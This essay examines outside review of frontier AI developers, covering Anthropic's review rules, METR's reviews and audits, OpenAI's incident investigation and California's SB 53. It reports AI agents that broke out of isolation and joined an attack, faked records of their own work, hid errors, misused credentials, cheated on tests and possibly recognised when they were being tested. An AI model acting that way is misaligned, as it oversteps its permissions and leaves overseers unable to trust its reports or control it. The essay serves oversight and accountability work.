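Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable. The test is whether the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which roughly means doubling the rate of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. Any of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

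The two conditions leave large gaps. Anthropic could redact most of a report on a model just below the threshold without needing an outside reviewer. It also doesn't need one for a highly capable model if it publishes nearly all of the report. The second exemption is easier to defend because anyone can examine the published argument, although no one is required to.

GovAI criticized the conditions as narrow. It accepted that suitable review organizations might be scarce, but argued that Anthropic could do more to change that, for example by committing to work with them, which would give people a reason to set them up.

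The LTBT can fill some of these gaps by requesting a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report, even when the two conditions don't hold. It did not request one for the report Anthropic published in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the LTBT should at least request one next time.

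### How Anthropic's external review works

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the LTBT must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They also need a reason to be candid, so Anthropic says it should not use a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with AI companies like itself.

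The reviewing organization, the people doing the review, and everyone above them in the organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have family or romantic ties to Anthropic staff or live with them.

The reviewers must receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. If everyone uses the full time, the public will read the review 37 days after the board receives the report, which is itself after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may eventually require this.

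Reviewers get a nearly complete report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It can also divide the sections among several reviewers. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they identify where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether any hidden material matters to their disagreements.

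The policy lets reviewers publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they keep secrets such as a model's design, cost and size. It does not require Anthropic to answer a critical review or reconsider its decision.

### Where METR has disagreed with Anthropic

METR has written several public reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments. Anthropic began arranging these reviews before its policy contained the current rules, and their terms have changed over time.

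The first review, in October 2025, covered the pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR concluded that, on balance, the redactions were justified.

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 between February 11 and early March 2026, when the model was already public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion that the risk was very low but raises two major objections to Anthropic's argument for it.

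Opus 4.6 may recognize when someone is testing it, which would make its good behavior in artificial scenarios weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR had also seen misbehavior that those tests had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice the rate of its predecessor, although METR warned that the comparison was rough.

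The other objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do by itself. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff members that METR later criticized in more detail. METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The review did improve the report. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and shared a draft of its criticisms on February 25. Anthropic then revised its text, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. The revisions mostly improved the argument, giving readers a better account of the model's risk without making the model safer.

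In its next review, published on May 8, METR accepted the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report but criticized the staff survey behind it. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that a model might speed up progress enormously without doing that. For example, AI systems might do all the programming, run every experiment and analyze the results while people only chose the direction of the research.

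METR handled the revisions to Anthropic's report well. It published one review of the report as first received and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommended reading the first review, whose summary states plainly that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as reassuring. The second review explains this only in a footnote and an appendix.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either spring review. It didn't, and it let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. In response to Anthropic's pre-publication check, METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review and changed nothing in the other. METR said it wanted Anthropic to be able to redact future reviews but not block them.

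### Did Anthropic's models cross the threshold?

By the autumn, METR had better terms and far more access. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 staff interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

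METR published two documents on November 5. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looks back at the August Risk Report, which covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold."

This may be the most important disagreement in any of METR's reviews because of what crossing the threshold could trigger. If METR means the RSP's threshold for automated research, crossing it would make a model "highly capable." Anthropic would then need an outside review of any significantly redacted report on the model, and its remaining promises to delay could apply. METR's view that a crossing is plausible doesn't trigger any of this, because Anthropic itself has to conclude that the model has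 crossed the threshold.

Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimates of the rate of progress, which show why the two might disagree. The estimates compare Anthropic's recent rate with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
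| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The RSP sets its threshold at double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. METR's central estimate is close to a doubling of the earlier rate, but METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 times the earlier rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the rate would then have been 1.2 times the earlier rate, which puts the threshold at 2.4 times. On this reading, METR's central estimate falls short of the threshold, although 2.4 is well within its range of uncertainty.

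Either verdict is therefore defensible. The estimates also describe the situation in October, so they are only indirect evidence about July's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine that evidence closely. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason that people worried about an AI race might share. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

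METR saw much more in the autumn than in the spring, but it had to leave out most of the best evidence, whereas Anthropic had removed almost nothing from METR's spring reviews. Deeper access probably makes a reviewer's verdict more reliable, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

The review also came too late to affect Anthropic's original decision, though it could inform the next one. METR published it 113 days after the date to which the August report applied.

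### Checking the procedure

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether the company kept the main procedural promises in its RSP. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

Such a reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, sent them to the board and the LTBT, shared full versions with at least 200 employees and investigated complaints from staff. The reviewer would not assess whether the Risk Reports were right, so Anthropic could pass even if the RSO had approved a poor argument through the correct process.

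Procedural checks are still useful, because a company may overlook its own lapses or understate them. Anthropic's list of its shortfalls in 2024 came from its own review. An outsider with the same records might have found more, or might have disagreed that all the listed ones posed minimal risk. But the RSP doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the results of the annual check, so the public may not learn them.

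Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine how any developer could have an independent party check whether it followed its own framework. They argue that this could make companies more likely to comply and give employees, investors and governments better grounds for trusting them. A review would also cost money, risk leaking sensitive information and embarrass a company that failed. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

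A company would have to settle six questions before such a review:

- Who does it?
- What information can the reviewer use?
- How does the reviewer judge compliance?
- What does the company disclose about the result?
- How do the findings affect development and deployment?
- When does the review take place?

Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each question, so that a company can start small. The question about consequences is probably the most important for a developer that judges itself. If the review has to happen before release, finding a breach can delay the release, but once the model is public, the company can respond by promising to do better next time.

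A compliance review works best where the framework is specific. A reviewer can easily check whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation before a launch, but it is much harder to check whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer would first have had to decide whose reading of the rule was correct. Having someone other than OpenAI make that decision could be one of the main benefits of a review, but OpenAI would have to give the reviewer the authority to make it.

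### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack while its own inquiry was under way. The two sides agreed on terms on July 29, 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes in unusual detail what they could and could not do.

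The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already proposed for this kind of inquiry, such as which models were involved and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the bad behavior. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behavior had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

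The investigators studied what the agents did, not what OpenAI's staff had decided. They were not asked why nobody was monitoring the research model or whether it had reached the Critical threshold, and both questions matter for the Preparedness Framework.

Within those limits, the investigators had good access, and it improved with each visit. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back. By the end they had about 1,300 records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They had also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

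The reviewers could not question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask OpenAI for data and rely on its assurance that the records were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

The investigation added a good deal about the agents' behavior:

- **Scale.** About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
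- **Motive.** The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored. Stealing its answers seemed less important to them.
- **Awareness.** Agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.
- **Concealment.** Some agents researched how to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell.

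These findings make the incident look more like a failure of control over a large group of agents than a few models cheating on a test. An investigator needs the original records to reach such findings, because a summary of which systems the agents broke into would not have revealed what the agents were trying to achieve.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyze most of it, which they acknowledged was a weakness in their methods. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

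OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, with exceptions noted in the text. OpenAI published its own account separately, and the investigators neither saw it in advance nor checked its claims.

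METR's original proposal was more ambitious. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to trace bad behavior back to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, so six days was enough only for a valuable first account.

In October, researchers from METR and Redwood who had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents reported gaps in it.

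### How much assurance can an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a common scale that would help readers tell a quick review from a thorough one. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards. An audit is therefore broader than a check of whether the company complies with its own framework, which might fall below those standards.

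The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth level, checking is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Audits at the two ends of the scale differ largely in what the auditor takes on trust. METR's work at OpenAI depended on OpenAI's honesty, because the company provided the data and described how it had selected them. That was reasonable because OpenAI had invited the investigation and kept sharing more, but it would be inadequate for a company with something to hide. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to pull records directly from the company's systems, and perhaps monitor those systems all year.

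That would be expensive, and an outside organization with permanent access to a developer's systems would be a tempting target for spies and thieves. A sensible scheme would therefore use the higher levels only where a wrong answer could be catastrophic.

METR has also shown that reviewers can compare several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Because METR assessed all four companies, none of them can easily dismiss a finding by saying its reviewer was unusually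 harsh.

### Audits and evaluations required by law

All the work described so far depended on a company's consent. Two sets of rules reduce that dependence.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, so they will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting reviewers. But Anthropic released at least five Claude Opus models between November 2025 and September 2026, so an annual auditor would often be examining decisions about models the company had already replaced. Auditors will also find vague promises as hard to check as compliance reviewers do.

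The EU Code of Practice concentrates on testing models. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for the most serious risks before its release, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator but found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must take account of the extra uncertainty. After release, developers are supposed to give some outside evaluators free access to the model so they can keep studying it.

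Both exceptions are understandable, but the developer initially decides whether a new model is similar enough to an old one and whether an applicant is qualified. A shortage of evaluators would make the second exception easier to use, which is another reason to want more evaluators.

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on advice from outside experts "as available and appropriate." That wording gives OpenAI more freedom than the Code's rule on evaluators does.

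### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish?

Accountants have worked on the problem of independence for much longer. Publicly traded American companies must have their accounts audited every year, and they pay the auditors themselves. This arrangement failed badly at the energy company Enron. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

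| | METR's Hugging Face investigation | METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic | Audit of a US public company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis | None, but free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis | The company pays a fee |
| Selection | OpenAI invited the investigators | By agreement with Anthropic | Independent directors on the company's board |
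| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, over six days | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Whatever records the auditor needs to give an opinion |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could redact non-public information | The company must publish the auditor's opinion with its accounts |

METR's free credits seem to compromise its independence less than an accounting firm's fees do. METR spent the credits on the investigation, so they weren't income in the usual sense, although it could hardly have done the work without them.

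But METR still needs companies to invite it back, because it could otherwise lose its only way to see the evidence. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR said it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. This is good evidence that refusing payment does not by itself make a reviewer independent.

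Selecting reviewers is the easiest of these problems to fix. Anthropic has partly fixed it by letting the LTBT approve reviewers for its formal process. The LTBT could choose them itself, as independent directors choose a company's financial auditor. OpenAI could give the same job to its board's Safety and Security Committee.

AI reviewers could copy the way financial auditors handle limited access. If a company withholds important records, the auditor can qualify its opinion or refuse to give one, and investors treat this as a serious warning. METR does an early version of this in its redaction statements, which tell readers whether important evidence is missing. These statements would have more effect if customers, investors or regulators reacted when METR reported a serious gap. In November, METR disclosed that most of the best evidence was missing, and Anthropic faced no formal consequence.

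The right to publish has improved in less than a year, from a general veto in the spring to redactions that METR can disclose. A company can still decide which evidence the public sees. Some of that control is necessary, since a careless disclosure could help thieves or reckless competitors. A regulator or another body without a commercial interest could make the final decision on disputed redactions, instead of the company under review.

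The comparison with accounting has limits. Thousands of experienced financial auditors apply detailed standards developed over many decades. AI reviewers have no agreed standard for how much risk is too much, and much of the published work comes from METR. METR also came up with the idea of safety frameworks, so it is knowledgeable but not entirely detached. A developer that had a dispute with METR would struggle to find another organization with the same experience. By 2028, every developer covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor each year.

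## What can the public learn from what developers publish?

Outside reviewers can see some of a company's private evidence, but customers, journalists, legislators and most researchers depend on what developers publish, mainly system cards and, in Anthropic's case, Risk Reports.

Developers' safety documents are most useful when they state the company's rule, evidence and decision. Readers can then check whether the decision follows the rule and is supported by the evidence, as the Midas Project did when it compared the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework. They can also compare documents from different dates to see whether a company's account has changed. When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, it said it wanted to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making." But the company writes these documents itself and chooses most of what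 goes into them.

### Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its models as of July 15. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, The Next Web reported.

Outsiders can easily check some things, such as the report's timing and how its ratings compare with February's. The report came out 30 days after the date it covers, the longest gap the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows.

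Readers can also follow much of the reasoning, because Anthropic divided its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight such ways, including undermining safety research and escaping the company's control. Mowshowitz objected that preparing for these eight tells the company little about dangers it hasn't thought of, and no one needs secret data to make or answer that objection.

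Readers have to take other claims on trust, such as Anthropic's argument that its training methods are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced widespread misalignment that it doesn't know about. To check this, a reader would need to know how Anthropic trained the models, and the company keeps many of those details secret. Mowshowitz singled out this claim as hard for an outsider to evaluate.

Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, in a report but does not plan to release it. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, while the released model Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On the company's overall index of test scores, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. Because Model 2 is not public, people outside the company cannot run their own tests to find out which result better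 reflects its lead over Mythos 5.

Readers can sometimes check a company's claim against its other publications. Anthropic argues in the report that its monitoring would probably catch a model attempting something catastrophic. Mowshowitz compared this with Anthropic's admission in July that its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company discovered the break-ins only after a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic may monitor its staff's everyday use of models more closely than it monitored those tests, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it is a good reason to ask how well the monitoring works.

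Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no chapter on cyberattacks and no rating for them, because Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that cyber incidents still influenced much of the report, including the misalignment rating and the sections on monitoring and security. Readers can therefore learn about particular incidents, but not how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models' hacking abilities are overall.

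Anthropic also disclosed things that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors with its biological weapons filters off. It also reported that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and that some agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The RSP requires Risk Reports to cover "noteworthy" departures from the safety practices described in the previous report. Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, but these examples suggest that it includes unflattering departures.

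### OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and cybersecurity but not in AI self-improvement. The table shows how far an outsider could check some of what the company reported.

| What OpenAI reported | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The model's ratings | Partly. Anyone can compare the explanation with the framework, but not with all the underlying results |
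| Its score on TerminalBench, a public test of computer tasks | Mostly, though the score depends on the software around the model |
| Its 80% success rate in simulated networks | No, because OpenAI built and ran the simulations |
| No evidence of long-range autonomy | Partly. Outsiders can try long tasks, but customers' versions have safeguards that may hide some abilities |
| Monitoring of staff use only after the fact | No, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness |

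The last row shows why admissions are often the most valuable part of a system card. Readers have more reason to believe a company when it reports something that makes it look worse, and they should be more careful with reassuring results that nobody else can reproduce.

The card also lacked a good result on long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it, so more openness could not have filled the gap.

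### What Anthropic may redact

The Anthropic policy gives four grounds for removing material from a public Risk Report.

| Ground | What it covers | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Export controls, national security rules and contracts with third parties | Little for laws, but Anthropic chooses which contracts to sign |
| Intellectual property | Technical details, training methods, trade secrets and other confidential business information | A great deal |
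| Public safety | Information that someone could exploit to cause harm | Some, because a company can often report a result without the dangerous details |
| Privacy | Personal information about individuals | Little |

The list is not exhaustive, since the policy introduces it with the words "include but are not limited to." Anthropic promises to minimize redactions, disclose each one and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level."

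When a developer marks each redaction, readers at least know that something is missing. In the contents list of the February report, Anthropic shows one appendix only as "Appendix redacted," so readers can't tell from that list whether it concerns a minor technical matter or an important part of the argument.

In an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed commercially sensitive material when disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit." This meant Anthropic was weighing its own commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing more. Technical employees could read the removed text, and Anthropic planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

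The promise to mark redactions also doesn't cover anything that Anthropic never put in the full report. For example, the full report has no chapter on cyberattacks, so no redaction mark shows readers that the topic is missing.

### Late, missing and incomplete reports

In 2025, critics mostly complained that companies were releasing models without publishing the usual safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Google and OpenAI both relied on labels they had chosen themselves, although people were already using the models.

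Timing has since become less of a problem, at least at some companies. Anthropic now says it publishes a system card with every model release, and OpenAI released its card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as the model. But a report published on time can still be incomplete, because the company may not know what has gone wrong.

Developers can't report incidents they haven't discovered. The clearest example involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it published the model's system card, the sabotage report and the February Risk Report without knowing about the incident. METR's spring reviews also came out before the discovery.

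Anthropic's first search led it to disclose three other incidents on July 30 but missed this one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found it after they were collecting transcripts for METR and realized that the search had left some out. The outside review therefore made the public record more complete before METR had published anything.

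Anthropic then widened the search from roughly 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is a useful check on the method, but the four incidents were similar, so finding them doesn't show how well the method would detect other kinds of misbehavior. Readers also have to trust a Claude model to recognize misconduct by other Claude models.

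### Which companies disclose the most?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six areas, including information sharing and risk assessment.

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C | 2.01 |
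| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D- | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | D- | F | F | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, ten of them about information sharing, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

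Every company did at least as well on information sharing as on risk assessment, and most did better. This suggests that companies find it easier to publish information than to produce good evidence about danger. Some of what they publish has little to do with capability thresholds. For example, the institute praised Anthropic for publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models.

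The index is a reasonable guide to large differences, such as the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but less reliable for small ones. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed about a company. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's August report.

A company can publish a lot and still not give the public enough evidence for its conclusion. METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but probably would not have done so from the original report alone. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also drew on material from their earlier sabotage review, including a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anyone who read only the February report therefore had good reason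 to be unconvinced.

### Models the public never sees

When a company releases a model, people expect a system card and can complain if none appears. A model used only inside the company has no release date, and outsiders may not know that it exists. For example, a research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned about the model only afterward. In August, OpenAI described that model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

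The RSP's 30-day rule requires an analysis once Anthropic decides that an internal model could be significantly riskier than any it has already analyzed publicly. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must also cover internal models that it has found to pose greater risks than those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The 30-day rule sensibly compares each new internal model with the models that Anthropic has analyzed publicly, so small increases in risk add up. Suppose the company builds five internal models in a row, each slightly riskier than the last. The fifth could require a report even if the first did not. If the rule compared each model with its predecessor instead, none might count as a significant increase.

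Risk Reports must also include a discussion of whether decisions to use these models internally between reports still seem reasonable, given what the company has learned since. This gives readers some information about decisions that had no public launch, although it may reach them months later.

Much of what is known about OpenAI's internal models comes from the company's own reports of things that went wrong. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a limited group of OpenAI staff had been using a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the company had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions and then restored limited access.

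Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. The incidents involved unreleased models during training and testing. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that models hid errors, misused login credentials and moved files online.

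In its November 18 account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI presented incident response and disclosure as part of the same system as its technical protections. These protections include isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them.

Incident reports are valuable, but they cover only failures that the company has noticed. They could leave out a very capable model that has behaved well so far, even if it would be dangerous if stolen. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before many staff have access, and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. Both steps would produce a record of a model's abilities even if no accident had occurred.

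Anthropic has also begun to publish more between its regular reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a fee or access restriction to reach data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact, but small failures can help readers judge how a model might behave when more is at stake.

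### Should companies publish more?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could help someone build a weapon, and a description of a security flaw could help someone exploit it. Publishing training methods could cost the company money and help competitors build dangerous models sooner.

Developers can often reduce the risk of misuse by publishing a summary instead of the full details. Anthropic published the average scores from its weapon-planning trial of Claude Opus 4, and readers could discuss whether the model had helped too much without seeing the plans. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of affected organizations, partly at their request, and gave fewer details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved, so the people who most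 needed the details could get them.

Summaries work less well when the confidential information is itself the evidence for a claim. If Anthropic says its training methods are unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment, readers who see only a summary of those methods mostly have to trust its judgement. Confidential sharing is better in such cases, because a reviewer can examine the methods and tell the public whether they support the claim. METR, for example, assessed four developers and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

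The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewer saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers could assess the passages missing from the public version, but they had no other internal data to test them against. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

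Trade secrets are the weakest reason for withholding information permanently, because they lose value as technology advances. A company could publish the passages it redacted after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless they would still help someone cause harm. That would be too late to affect the original decision, but staff would know that outsiders would eventually read their reasoning, and the public could find out whether past redactions had been justified.

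### Who can act on what they read?

Publication changes little unless someone understands the information and can act on it. For example, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, and Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later. A week after that, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which encouraged other developers to do the same. Anthropic could act on OpenAI's disclosure because it had its own records to search and staff who knew what to look for.

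U.S. Rep. Casar then questioned Anthropic about its incidents. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the earliest had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The letter used the company's disclosures fairly, but its accuracy depended on them. It relied on Anthropic's statement that the earliest incident took place in April. The company's September account dated the earliest incident to January, which meant it had gone undetected for about seven months.

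Most readers have less time and expertise than a congressional office. Much of the press coverage of the August report focused on the new misalignment rating, and the 133 million unfiltered exchanges got less attention. Few people will read 186 pages closely enough to find such details, and fewer can judge how much they matter.

The people with the most expertise often have little power. METR's researchers could tell Anthropic that its February evidence was weak, but they couldn't make the company collect more or delay a model. A member of Congress can publicly demand an explanation but usually needs a committee's support to compel one. Disclosure can restrain a developer that doesn't want to change its plans only if someone with legal authority can understand the evidence or employ people who can.

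## Can the law hold a developer to its own framework?

Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer that fails to follow its published safety framework breaks state law. The state's attorney general can ask a court to fine the developer, a power that outside reviewers and watchdog groups lack.

SB 53 leaves developers to decide matters such as how much risk is acceptable, which tests are good enough and when they must stop. It requires them to publish their rules on these matters, follow them, and not mislead anyone about them. US regulators have long handled privacy in much the same way. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that sells customers' data after promising not to, even if the sale would otherwise have been legal.

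This approach suits a field in which tests go out of date within months, because a legislature could not rewrite detailed thresholds that quickly. The drawback is that the law is only as strict as the company's own text, so it requires little of a developer that makes few commitments.

### Which developers does SB 53 cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses two tests, one for computing power and one for revenue. A "frontier model" is one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later training. If a model's original training takes 0.8 × 10^26 calculations and reinforcement learning takes another 0.3 × 10^26, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

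A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish and follow a framework. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents, publish basic information about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to meet these duties.

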